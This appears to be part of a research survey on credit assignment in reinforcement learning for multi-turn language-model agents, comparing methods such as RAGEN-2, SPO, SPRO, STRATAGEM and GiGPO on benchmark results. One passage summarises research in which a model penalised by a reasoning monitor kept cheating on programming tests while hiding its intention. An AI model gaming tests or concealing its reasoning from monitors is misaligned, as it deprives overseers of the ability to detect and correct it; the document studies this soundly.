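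### Varied wording that ignores the position

A less visible failure is reasoning that stays varied but no longer depends on the situation. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) calls this template collapse. For example, a model playing Sokoban might write a differently worded paragraph about planning carefully at every position, but never mention where the boxes are.

Developers often monitor reasoning by its entropy, which can't detect this. Let $X$ be everything the model sees before it reasons and $Z$ the reasoning. Then

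$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

$H(Z)$ is the total variety of the reasoning $Z$. The usual entropy measures track $H(Z\mid X)$, the variety of the reasoning within one situation $X$. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is how much can be inferred from the reasoning about the situation that produced it.

In an example with two equally common positions and four stock sentences, a healthy model uses the first two sentences in one position and the last two in the other, with equal odds. The total entropy is 2 bits, of which 1 bit is entropy within a position and 1 bit is mutual information between position and sentence. A collapsed model uses all four sentences with equal odds in both positions, so the entropy within a position rises to 2 bits and the mutual information falls to zero. Someone who monitored only the entropy within a position would think the reasoning had become richer.

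To estimate mutual information during training, Wang, Gui and colleagues take $G$ reasoning texts from each of $P$ prompts. They compute $L_{i,k,j}$, the log-probability of text $k$ from prompt $i$ if the model had seen prompt $j$ instead. The simplest measure is the share of texts that are most probable after their own prompt. With 64 prompts, fully collapsed reasoning would score about 1.6 percent, which is chance. A finer measure is

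$$\hat I=\frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|}\Big(L_{i,k,i}-\log\frac{1}{P}\sum_j e^{L_{i,k,j}}\Big)$$

where $|Z_{i,k}|$ is the length of the text in tokens. The version that predicted success best also rescales this number. Neither measure needs a second model, though comparing 128 texts with 8 prompts takes 1,024 scorings.

The term in large brackets can't exceed $\log P$. For 8 prompts and texts of 100 tokens, $\hat I$ is therefore at most 0.021. Halving the length doubles that limit, so shorter reasoning could score higher without depending more on the situation. The measure also doesn't test whether reasoning is true. The false claim about the right-hand column would score well because it is specific to its board, and so would a plain copy of the board.

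In runs without a remedy, the measure fell before success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy, so it is the better monitor but not a very precise one. Reasoning also became shorter in all eight environments examined. Wang, Gui and colleagues treat this as another sign of collapse, but one of the eight results came from a Sokoban run that used their remedy, so shorter reasoning can accompany improvement.

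### Does weak reward signal cause the collapse?

Their explanation divides each update into a task part, which comes from differences in reward, and a regularization part, which comes from the drift penalty and a bonus for entropy. For one prompt, the task part is an average of advantages times gradients. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

$$\Big\|\frac1G\sum_g(R_g-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_g)\Big\|\le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid X)}$$

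where $\tau_g$ is trajectory $g$ and $C$ depends on the size of the gradients. If all attempts at a prompt earn nearly the same reward, the task part must be small. Measurements fit this. When Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient grew with the variance and the regularization gradient stayed the same size. They infer that on low-variance prompts regularization takes over and erases the differences between situations.

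The last step is doubtful because terms of equal size can still push in different directions, and the drift penalty pulls the policy towards its original model, whose reasoning does depend on the prompt. The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause. But varying the strength of both terms changed entropy much more than mutual information. If regularization caused the collapse, weakening it should have restored the link between reasoning and situation. The bound also assumes that the advantages are not divided by their standard deviation. GRPO does divide them, which cancels the square root for any group with unequal rewards.

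A separate experiment trained four Sokoban models, each on one quarter of the prompts ranked by reward variance. Success rates were 21.1 and 19.5 percent for the two high-variance quarters and 10.7 and 11.0 percent for the two low-variance ones, and the information measure fell from 0.95 to 0.73. Variance clearly matters for learning, but regularization may not be the reason, since attempts with nearly identical rewards provide little training signal regardless of regularization.

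### What filtering by variance achieves

The proposed filter ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90 percent. If eight prompts have variances of 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, it keeps the first three. It keeps fewer prompts as more of them produce uniform rewards.

With PPO and a three-billion-parameter model, the filter raised peak success from 12.9 to 28.9 percent on Sokoban and from 67.0 to 77.9 percent on Frozen Lake, but hardly changed results on two mathematics tasks. The average over tasks rose for all eleven combinations of model, algorithm and input type, though by only 0.8 points with Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, performance on Frozen Lake fell by 3 points.

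Another comparison makes the Sokoban gain look smaller. It kept the number of trajectories per update at 128 but divided them differently between prompts and attempts:

| Prompts × attempts | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 1 | 23.6% | Not possible |
| 64 × 2 | 18.8% | 27.3% |
| 32 × 4 | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| 8 × 16 | 15.6% | 23.6% |

Using 32 prompts without the filter did slightly better than using 8 with it, so much of the gain over the standard 8 × 16 arrangement could come from training on more varied positions. The best filtered run beat the best unfiltered one by 3.2 points. The filter also shortened training steps by 26 to 41 percent.

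One result is evidence against using mutual information to predict performance. Keeping every prompt but only the trajectories with the highest and lowest rewards raised the success rate from 12.9 to 16.8 percent, even though the mutual information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

The filter works only if variance reflects how the model played. On Frozen Lake, its advantage disappeared when 80 percent or more of the movement was random. Card games could have the same problem, because a deal decided by luck has high variance however well anyone plays. Wang, Gui and colleagues suggest checking, before using the filter, whether variance differs much between prompts. The standard deviation of the variances, divided by their mean, was above 1.1 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped and 0.33 in a Frozen Lake setting where it lowered performance by 5 points. Three settings are limited evidence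 for a general rule.

### Splitting credit between sentences

None of these remedies changes how credit is divided within a response. *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes this by sampling continuations, as VinePPO does. It cuts the response into segments with equal numbers of low-probability tokens, where the text could most easily have gone another way. It then samples nine continuations from each cut and credits each segment with the change in average result between the segment's start and end. SPO applies this credit only to the low-probability tokens and masks the others out of the update.

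On school mathematics with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 45.7 percent and SPO reached 56.7. SPO without the mask reached 55.0. Adding only the mask to GRPO raised its score to 53.6, which is most of the improvement. But the mask keeps some of the possible tokens at a position and drops others, so constant errors in the credit no longer cancel.

For longer reasoning, SPO arranges its continuations in a tree and trains on them too. With answers limited to 2,000 tokens, it scored 73.6 percent on competition mathematics, compared with 62.0 for GRPO. With a limit of 32,000, SPO scored 84.8 and GRPO 84.0, so SPO mainly helped the model reach answers within a short limit.

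These experiments used only single answers. In a 20-turn game with five segments per response, sampling nine continuations from each cut would take about as much play as 450 full games. SPO also wouldn't catch the false argument in tic-tac-toe, because finer credit goes to the sentence that decided the move, whether or not that sentence is true. Miscounting the column leads the model straight to the winning square and raises its chance of winning from 0.6 to 1, so the false sentence would get the entire +0.4.

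Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, avoid extra sampling. Their method, SPRO, compares the policy with a frozen copy of its starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and adds up the log-ratios through token $t$:

$$C_{i,t}=\beta\sum_{j\le t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,j}\mid\cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,j}\mid\cdot)},\qquad \hat A_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma}+C_{i,t}-\bar C_t$$

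where $\bar C_t$ is the average at token $t$ over all responses long enough to have one. (Zhang's survey describes SPRO as deleting a step and measuring the drop in accuracy, but the method deletes nothing.)

Wu and colleagues justify this with a theorem that any language model is optimal for some reward function, but that function may differ from the one the task uses. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the added term is zero. Later it gives extra credit to whatever training has already made more likely, which could include a false argument that happened to win.

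In SPRO's added term, the log-ratios of earlier tokens don't depend on token $t$, so they average out like any baseline. This leaves the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which is the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. Many methods penalize this distance, but SPRO's added term increases it.

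SPRO nevertheless averaged 36.6 percent on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 32.3 percent for GRPO, and its responses were nearly a third shorter. The paper's reported gain of 12.9 percent is relative. These tests also used only single-turn answers. Over many turns, token 500 might be a move in one game and the middle of an argument in another, which would make the comparison noisier.

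### What reasoning receives in multi-turn methods

Several methods that vary credit within a response do have multi-turn tests, but most of them give the reasoning less attention than the move.

*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that moves made up less than 16 percent of the generated tokens in four environments, and 4 percent in one Sokoban set-up. Its method, ActFocus, gives less weight to reasoning tokens and more to uncertain move tokens. With PPO and a three-billion-parameter model, ActFocus raised final success on Sokoban from 26.2 to 37.5 percent. *TRCA* (2026) instead removes reasoning tokens from the update.

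*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACTOR, a method that divides a turn's credit among its tokens. FACTOR shows a copy of the model what happened after the turn and gives more credit to the tokens that the copy rates as more probable in hindsight. If the turn was bad, the less probable tokens get more blame. The tokens' shares always average to the turn's credit, so they cannot change its size or sign. Removing the token-level step made almost no difference on ALFWorld but lowered performance by 1.6 points on WebShop and 2.1 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks.

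*VAGEN* (2025), which trains agents that see images, adds a turn's advantage at its last token and passes it backwards through the turn with token-level GAE. VETTA's token head instead adjusts credit around the turn's average.

| Method | What reasoning tokens receive |
|---|---|
| ActFocus | The usual credit at reduced weight |
| TRCA | Nothing |
| FACTOR | The trajectory's credit, the same on every turn |
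| VAGEN | The turn's credit, fading towards the start of the response if $\lambda<1$, plus changes in the critic's values |
| VETTA | The turn's credit, plus or minus an adjustment from the critic |

Even after VETTA's adjustments, every displayed word can still have positive credit. In a household task described by Chen and colleagues, picking up a book earned a turn advantage of 2.35. The word "from" in that command was adjusted by −0.70, which left its credit at about +1.65. Training would make a false sentence in a good turn less likely only if the adjustment were much more negative.

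Leaving reasoning out of the update carries a different risk. If the reasoning ends with a decision to push the box left, the move that follows has a probability close to 1 and almost no gradient, so an update restricted to the move can do little to change that decision. He, Zhu and colleagues argue that the useful signal lies in the moves, because uncertainty about move tokens had a correlation of 0.54 with reward variance and uncertainty about reasoning tokens had almost none. But an average over hundreds of reasoning tokens could easily hide the few that settled the move. ActFocus's gains may have come from removing more noise than useful signal.

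### Stratagem scores the reasoning itself

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts from SPIRAL's self-play and its three games and adds scores for the quality of the reasoning. It gets the scores by prompting GPT-4 with criteria, so it depends on a language-model judge but does not train a reward model. GPT-4 scores a fraction of the trajectories, and the rest get the average score.

The trajectory's credit becomes

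$$A_{\text{mod}}=A_{\text{game}}\,\varphi+\beta\,\psi,\qquad\beta=0.2$$

Here $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the reasoning would transfer to other subjects, based on whether it uses general concepts, clear structure and stated principles. The second score, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent over the game.

Because $\varphi$ multiplies $A_{\text{game}}$, a loss with $A_{\text{game}}=-1$ brings no penalty if the reasoning is entirely game-specific ($\varphi=0$) and the full penalty if it is abstract ($\varphi=1$). If abstract reasoning won no more often than any other kind, its average credit from this term would be zero. So $\varphi$ makes the model learn more from games with abstract reasoning, but it doesn't reward abstraction as such. Only $\psi$ rewards the text regardless of the result.

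The criteria for $\varphi$ also don't check whether the reasoning is correct. The paper's own example of abstract reasoning multiplies two payoffs by their probabilities, then recommends the option with the highest expected utility without adding the two products. Both scores apply to a whole trajectory, so they can't single out one bad sentence.

Stratagem scored 76 percent on 500 mathematics problems, compared with 71 for SPIRAL. Other gains are based on few questions. On a 2024 competition, Stratagem scored 20 percent and the untrained model 10, a difference of three questions out of 30. Five annotators rated 50 trajectories on a five-point scale and gave Stratagem's reasoning 4.06 for abstraction and 4.18 for progression, compared with 3.24 and 3.08 for SPIRAL's. Two other language models mostly agreed with GPT-4's scores. Those scores are therefore unlikely to reflect one judge's quirks,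 but the models and annotators could all have given higher scores to the same style.

### Should training reward the reasoning text?

The case for rewarding the reasoning directly is that rewards based only on results don't measure its quality. In RAGEN, the reasoning got shorter, and false descriptions of the game still earned high rewards. Stratagem's benchmark gains suggest that a judge can provide guidance that wins and losses don't. Leaving the reasoning unrewarded doesn't guarantee that it will be honest either, as the tic-tac-toe example shows.

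The argument against rewarding the reasoning text is that it trains the model to write what the judge likes, and the text can then stop reflecting how the model chooses its action. The best-known evidence comes from an OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025). *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read the reasoning and lowered the reward when it found a plan to cheat. A little of this training helped. With more, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention, which made its reasoning less useful for monitoring.

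That experiment penalized descriptions of misconduct, whereas Stratagem rewards a style of analysis, so the danger may be smaller in a board game. But Stratagem's evaluation wouldn't reveal it, because benchmark scores and ratings of the text don't show whether the model's moves depend on what it wrote. A more direct test would be to alter the reasoning, for instance by reversing a claim about the board, and check whether the move changes.

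If people need to read the reasoning to supervise the model, the evidence favors using judges only for monitoring and not in the reward. RAGEN-2 is consistent with this, since it uses its information measure only to monitor the reasoning and filters prompts by reward. If only performance matters, a small reward like Stratagem's $\psi$ is easier to defend.

In games, an intermediate option is to have code check factual claims about the board and penalize false ones, including the miscounted column. This would need no judge, and writing style wouldn't affect the penalty. But the model could still avoid the penalty by stating only trivial facts, or none, and choosing its move on other grounds.

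## How strong is the evidence that finer credit works better?

Most comparisons between trajectory-level and turn-level credit use the same two benchmarks, ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld, the agent does six types of household chores, with up to 50 turns per task. WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.1 million products, where the agent has to buy one that matches a written request.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed after training, for two sizes of Qwen2.5. The number after a ± sign is the spread over three seeds, where a paper reports it. GRPO is the trajectory-level baseline. Feng and colleagues measured the first two rows, and each later row comes from the paper that introduced that method.

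| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 ± 3.6 | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 77.6 ± 5.2 | 66.1 ± 3.7 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 65.0 ± 3.2 | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 3.2 |
| ProxMO | 90.6 | 67.1 | 94.5 | 76.5 |
| HGPO, two earlier steps in view | 92.8 ± 1.1 | 71.5 ± 4.0 | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 78.5 ± 1.4 |
| HGPO, four earlier steps in view | 94.9 ± 0.9 | 78.1 ± 2.1 | 96.0 ± 0.5 | 79.3 ± 1.2 |
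| MCGPO | 93.7 ± 1.4 | 78.1 ± 3.0 | 96.3 ± 0.9 | 81.2 ± 5.0 |
| AdaStep | Not tested | Not tested | 97.7 ± 0.8 | 82.4 ± 1.2 |
| GRAFT | 97.4 ± 0.4 | 82.3 ± 1.0 | 98.4 ± 0.6 | 82.8 ± 0.6 |

STAPO, from Qi and colleagues, scored 92.2 and 69.0 with the smaller model.

The rows come from different experiments, so the steady progress they appear to show could partly reflect differences in setup. Groups of eight trajectories are standard, but other settings vary. MCGPO trained for 250 updates, whereas the GiGPO paper describes checkpoints only up to iteration 140 and the HGPO paper up to iteration 160. On WebShop, HGPO's agents could take up to 30 turns and MCGPO's up to 15.

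MCGPO's three seeds are separate training runs, but He and colleagues used three seeds for evaluation, which apparently means they tested one trained model three times. If so, their ± figures leave out the differences between training runs, which are often larger than the differences between tests of the same model.

### The same baseline, measured again

At 1.5 billion parameters, the HGPO, STAPO, MCGPO and GRAFT papers all give the same GRPO scores, 72.8 and 56.8, because they copied them from Feng and colleagues. The next table includes only scores that differ enough to have come from separate measurements.

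| Benchmark and model | GRPO, lowest to highest | GiGPO, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 70.3–72.8 | 85.2–93.3 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6–80.5 | 89.5–95.6 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 52.2–56.8 | 62.3–73.2 |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1–67.2 | 72.8–77.8 |

GRPO's ranges are narrow partly because few people reran it. GiGPO's are wide partly because runs differ in how much history the agent sees. When He and colleagues showed the smaller model four earlier steps instead of two, GiGPO rose from 90.2 to 93.3 on ALFWorld and from 66.5 to 73.2 on WebShop. The extra history raised scores more than switching from GiGPO to HGPO's new credit rule, which added 1.6 to 2.6 points on ALFWorld and about 5 on WebShop when the amount of history was held fixed.

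The amount of history agents see doesn't fully explain the differences in GiGPO's reported scores. When He and colleagues ran GiGPO with two earlier steps visible to the agent, it scored 3.5 points higher on ALFWorld than in Feng and colleagues' original experiments, where agents also saw two earlier steps, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Reported PPO results vary far more, so a claim to beat PPO means little without knowing whose PPO result was the baseline. For the seven-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, Feng and colleagues report 80.4 percent, He and colleagues report 77.1 percent, and Wang and colleagues report 43.2 percent in the AdaStep paper.

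Wang and colleagues' results with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, show how weak a baseline can be. The untrained model completed 77.6 percent of familiar ALFWorld tasks when prompted with ReAct, a format that alternates reasoning and actions. After GRPO training it also completed 77.6 percent, and on unfamiliar tasks it did worse than the prompted model, 74.0 against 81.0. (GiGPO scored 88.0 and 83.1.)

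In *STATE2STATE*, Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning as a baseline and got 86.4 and 85.8, about as good as GiGPO. The baseline algorithm may not have been plain GRPO, but the paper presents it as ordinary training on the tasks. Their own method first trains the model to reach positions found by random exploration. This raised the scores to 90.7 and 93.3, so better preparation can evidently add as much as many of the new credit rules do.

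### GiGPO's lead over GRPO mostly holds

Comparisons within a paper are fairer than those between papers. In four papers, the authors appear to have measured the GRPO and GiGPO scores themselves on at least one benchmark.

| Source | Model | GiGPO's lead on ALFWorld | GiGPO's lead on WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.9 | 8.2 |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.2 | 6.7 |
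| Fang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.9 | 10.1 |
| Fang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | GRPO score copied |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2 | GRPO score copied |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 10.4 | 7.9 |

GiGPO led by at least 9.7 points in seven of the eight ALFWorld comparisons and by at least 6.7 in all six on WebShop, which is more than the usual variation between seeds. In the eighth ALFWorld comparison, which used Qwen3-1.7B, the two methods tied at 71.1 percent, but GiGPO led by almost 26 points on WebShop with the same model.

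Larger credits are unlikely to be the main reason for GiGPO's lead over GRPO. GiGPO adds a second credit to GRPO's at full weight, so its credits are often about twice as large, while the penalty for drifting from the original model stays the same. But HGPO's ablation included a version that used only the comparison between moves from the same position, without the doubling, and it did as well as GiGPO.

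Discounting is a more serious alternative explanation for GiGPO's lead over GRPO. GiGPO discounts later rewards by 0.95 per step, so it favours quick successes, whereas GRPO scores every success 1 and every failure 0. Agents that finish sooner also run out of turns less often, so some of the lead could come from rewarding speed. Giving GRPO a discounted final result would test this, because it would reward speed while still crediting every turn in an attempt equally.

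### Smaller gains are harder to trust

ProxMO scores 90.6 percent on ALFWorld, 5.4 points above the GiGPO score in the ProxMO paper. But He and colleagues got about the same score from GiGPO with two earlier steps, and a higher one with four. STAPO's 92.2 percent is also within the range of GiGPO scores, as are both methods' WebShop scores. ProxMO and STAPO may still help, but these comparisons don't show whether they do.

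HGPO's lead over GiGPO did not always hold when another laboratory compared them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B, HGPO scored 3.9 points higher than GiGPO on ALFWorld but 1.9 points lower on WebShop. With Qwen3-1.7B, HGPO completed 43.4 percent of WebShop tasks, compared with 64.6 percent for GiGPO.

GraphGPO, which credits steps by how close they come to a recorded success, has replicated better. The smaller model originally scored 92.7 on ALFWorld and 78.7 on WebShop. When Zhang and colleagues retrained it with GraphGPO, it scored 92.6 and 77.0. Both WebShop scores are above every GiGPO score for that model, so this gain probably isn't specific to one set-up.

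MCGPO adds its preferences to GraphGPO and keeps all other settings the same. With Qwen2.5, it scored 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than GraphGPO. If we treat the training runs as independent, the standard errors of these gains are 1.3 to 3.0 points. The evaluations used 128 tasks, so the 1.04-point gain on ALFWorld is little more than one extra task. The evidence from WebShop with Qwen3 is stronger. MCGPO gained 4.0 points with the four-billion-parameter model and 5.2 with the eight-billion-parameter model, and it scored higher than GraphGPO in all six pairs of runs.

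AdaStep and GRAFT score above GiGPO's whole range, but details other than their central ideas matter a great deal. AdaStep can estimate a position's weight only if the group made at least two different moves there, each at least twice, with some variation in the results. For other positions the designer has to choose a default:

| Default weight | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2 | 80.1 |
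| Average of the estimated weights | 96.1 | 77.0 |
| 1, as in GiGPO | 97.6 | 82.4 |

GiGPO scored 92.7 and 77.6 in the same paper. On each benchmark, the worst default removes the gain over GiGPO. Wang and colleagues chose the default that did best on both, which may have slightly inflated the final scores.

GRAFT's credit comes closest to the definition of advantage when it isn't normalized. That version scored well above the copied GRPO score on WebShop (72.9 against 56.8) but slightly below it on ALFWorld (71.3 against 72.8), so more accurate advantage estimates can't be the only reason for GRAFT's high scores.

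### Why the survey has no leaderboard

Zhang examined the full text of papers on 42 credit-assignment methods and recorded each paper's baselines, whether the training budgets matched, and whether an ablation isolated the credit rule. The audit also covers uncertainty, overhead and the details of any replay.

Zhang doesn't rank the methods, because their papers use different models, tasks, budgets and evaluators. A gain over one paper's baseline can't be compared with a gain over another's. Zhang also warns against treating statistics about the 42 papers as rates for the whole field, because those papers were not a random sample of the 56 core methods the survey covers.

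Two researchers also independently coded each paper for six difficulties that its method might address, and agreed on 223 of the 252 entries. In their final count, 32 of the 42 methods address the difficulty of checking whether an intermediate step was right. This difficulty motivates new credit rules but also makes them hard to test, because nobody knows the correct credit to compare them with.

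Zhang asks that claims about credit assignment be tested with an ablation that keeps the model, data, optimizer and number of trajectories the same. MCGPO's comparison with GraphGPO comes close to this standard. GRAFT's comparison with GiGPO falls short because Yao and colleagues took GiGPO's scores from earlier papers, although they followed GiGPO's training settings.

Zhang also separates evidence by how researchers evaluate the alternative to a move. Replaying both moves from a restored position gives the strongest evidence. Comparing moves in recorded games is weaker, because it works only if both moves had a real chance of being played and nothing missing from the record influenced both the choice and the result. GiGPO and its successors rely on recorded games. ALFWorld is a simulation that can restore positions, so researchers could check a sample of the credits these methods assign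 there by replay.

### What else changes along with the credit

The methods in the first table reuse the games that GRPO would play anyway. Continuation and tree methods generate more text or trajectories. For Tree-GRPO, the additional trajectories accounted for about two of the five points gained.

**Extra information.** ΔBelief-RL and IGPO use the correct answer to credit each turn, whereas GRPO uses it only to score the final result. MCGPO gets progress information from WebShop's scoring program. Zhang and colleagues tested whether GraphGPO would benefit from receiving this information as rewards. In a single run, GraphGPO with these rewards completed 69.8 percent of WebShop tasks, compared with 78.1 percent for MCGPO and an average of 77.0 percent for GraphGPO without them. The information alone therefore did not improve GraphGPO, though different reward weights might have worked better.

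MT-GRPO and MARSHAL change what they reward the model for as well as how they assign credit. MT-GRPO changes how much a search counts relative to an answer, and MARSHAL's results in tic-tac-toe depend partly on a bonus for short responses.

Positions recur unusually often in ALFWorld, which suits GiGPO and GRAFT. Question answering with a search engine is a harder test for them because the agent's text rarely repeats exactly. Yao and colleagues report average scores over seven question sets. With a three-billion-parameter model, GRAFT scored 45.2 and GiGPO 42.1. With a seven-billion-parameter model, GRAFT scored 48.6 and GiGPO 47.2.

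These averages overstate GRAFT's lead over GiGPO. GRAFT's seven published scores have a mean of 43.6 for the smaller model and 47.6 for the larger one, both lower than its published averages. GiGPO's published averages match the means of its scores. Comparing means, GRAFT leads by 1.5 points for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger one, instead of 3.1 and 1.4. The paper's main text doesn't explain why GRAFT's published averages are higher than its means.

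GiGPO's lead over Search-R1, an earlier search agent, is also uncertain evidence for finer credit. With seven billion parameters, GiGPO's average was 8.7 points higher, but the lead falls to 4.9 points without one test set, Bamboogle, where GiGPO scored 68.9 and Search-R1 scored 36.8. Such a large gap on one set could come from a difference in scoring or in the search engine as easily as from better credit.

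### Checking credit against the right answer

Success rates are indirect evidence, since a method can raise them without assigning credit better. He et al. and Wang et al. also checked the credits themselves, but against other estimates.

He et al. compared credit estimates with those from "Oracle groups", in which all steps share the same position and visible history. Trajectory-level credit differed more from the Oracle credit than GiGPO's credit did. But most Oracle groups are small, so their averages are noisy, and the groups come from the same games as the credits being tested.

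Wang and colleagues instead used held-out games to estimate each move's advantage in 3,666 groups of matching WebShop positions. AdaStep's credit had a lower average squared error against these estimates than GiGPO's credit or step credit at half weight or none. If the held-out games are independent of the others, noise in the estimates adds about the same amount to every method's error, so the ranking should still be right. This is good evidence that AdaStep's weights do what they are designed to do, except where positions that look alike differ in some hidden way.

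Pernot and Retault's maze experiment goes further because the exact advantages are known. Using them made learning about twice as fast when critical turns were rare, but the learner was a small network that wrote no reasoning.

Kuhn poker would allow a similar test with a language model. The game has six possible deals and only twelve situations where a player must choose between two legal moves. Sampling 1,000 short responses in each situation, or 12,000 in total, would measure every move's probability with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. A program could then calculate the value of each situation and the advantage of each move by adding up all the ways the game can go. Researchers could compare those numbers with the credits from GRPO, a critic, continuation rollouts and any other method, and see how each method's errors change during training.

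### Larger models

The trained models whose scores appear above have at most eight billion parameters. CRAB, the self-play method that subtracts a position value at each turn, beat RAE on models including Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is far larger and learned from trajectory-level credit, but its training used single answers, so it provides little evidence about credit over many turns.

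It isn't clear whether the gains shrink as models grow. When agents saw two earlier steps, HGPO's average lead over GiGPO fell from 3.4 points with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.7 with seven billion. When they saw four, it fell from 2.7 to 0.1. He and colleagues suggest that weaker models take more redundant steps, so there is more for better credit assignment to correct. But MCGPO's lead on WebShop grew slightly between four and eight billion parameters. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, GiGPO's lead over GRPO on ALFWorld was about the same with both sizes of Qwen2.5.

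ALFWorld can't settle whether finer credit works better for large models, because the benchmark is nearly solved. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2 completed 96.4 percent of familiar tasks with ReAct prompting and no training on the benchmark. WebShop leaves more room for improvement, since GLM-5.2 completed only 23.5 percent of its tasks. AdaStep's much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 65.2 percent after training. Comparing GRPO with GiGPO on WebShop, using a large model, the same training budget and several seeds, would be more useful than another small gain on ALFWorld.
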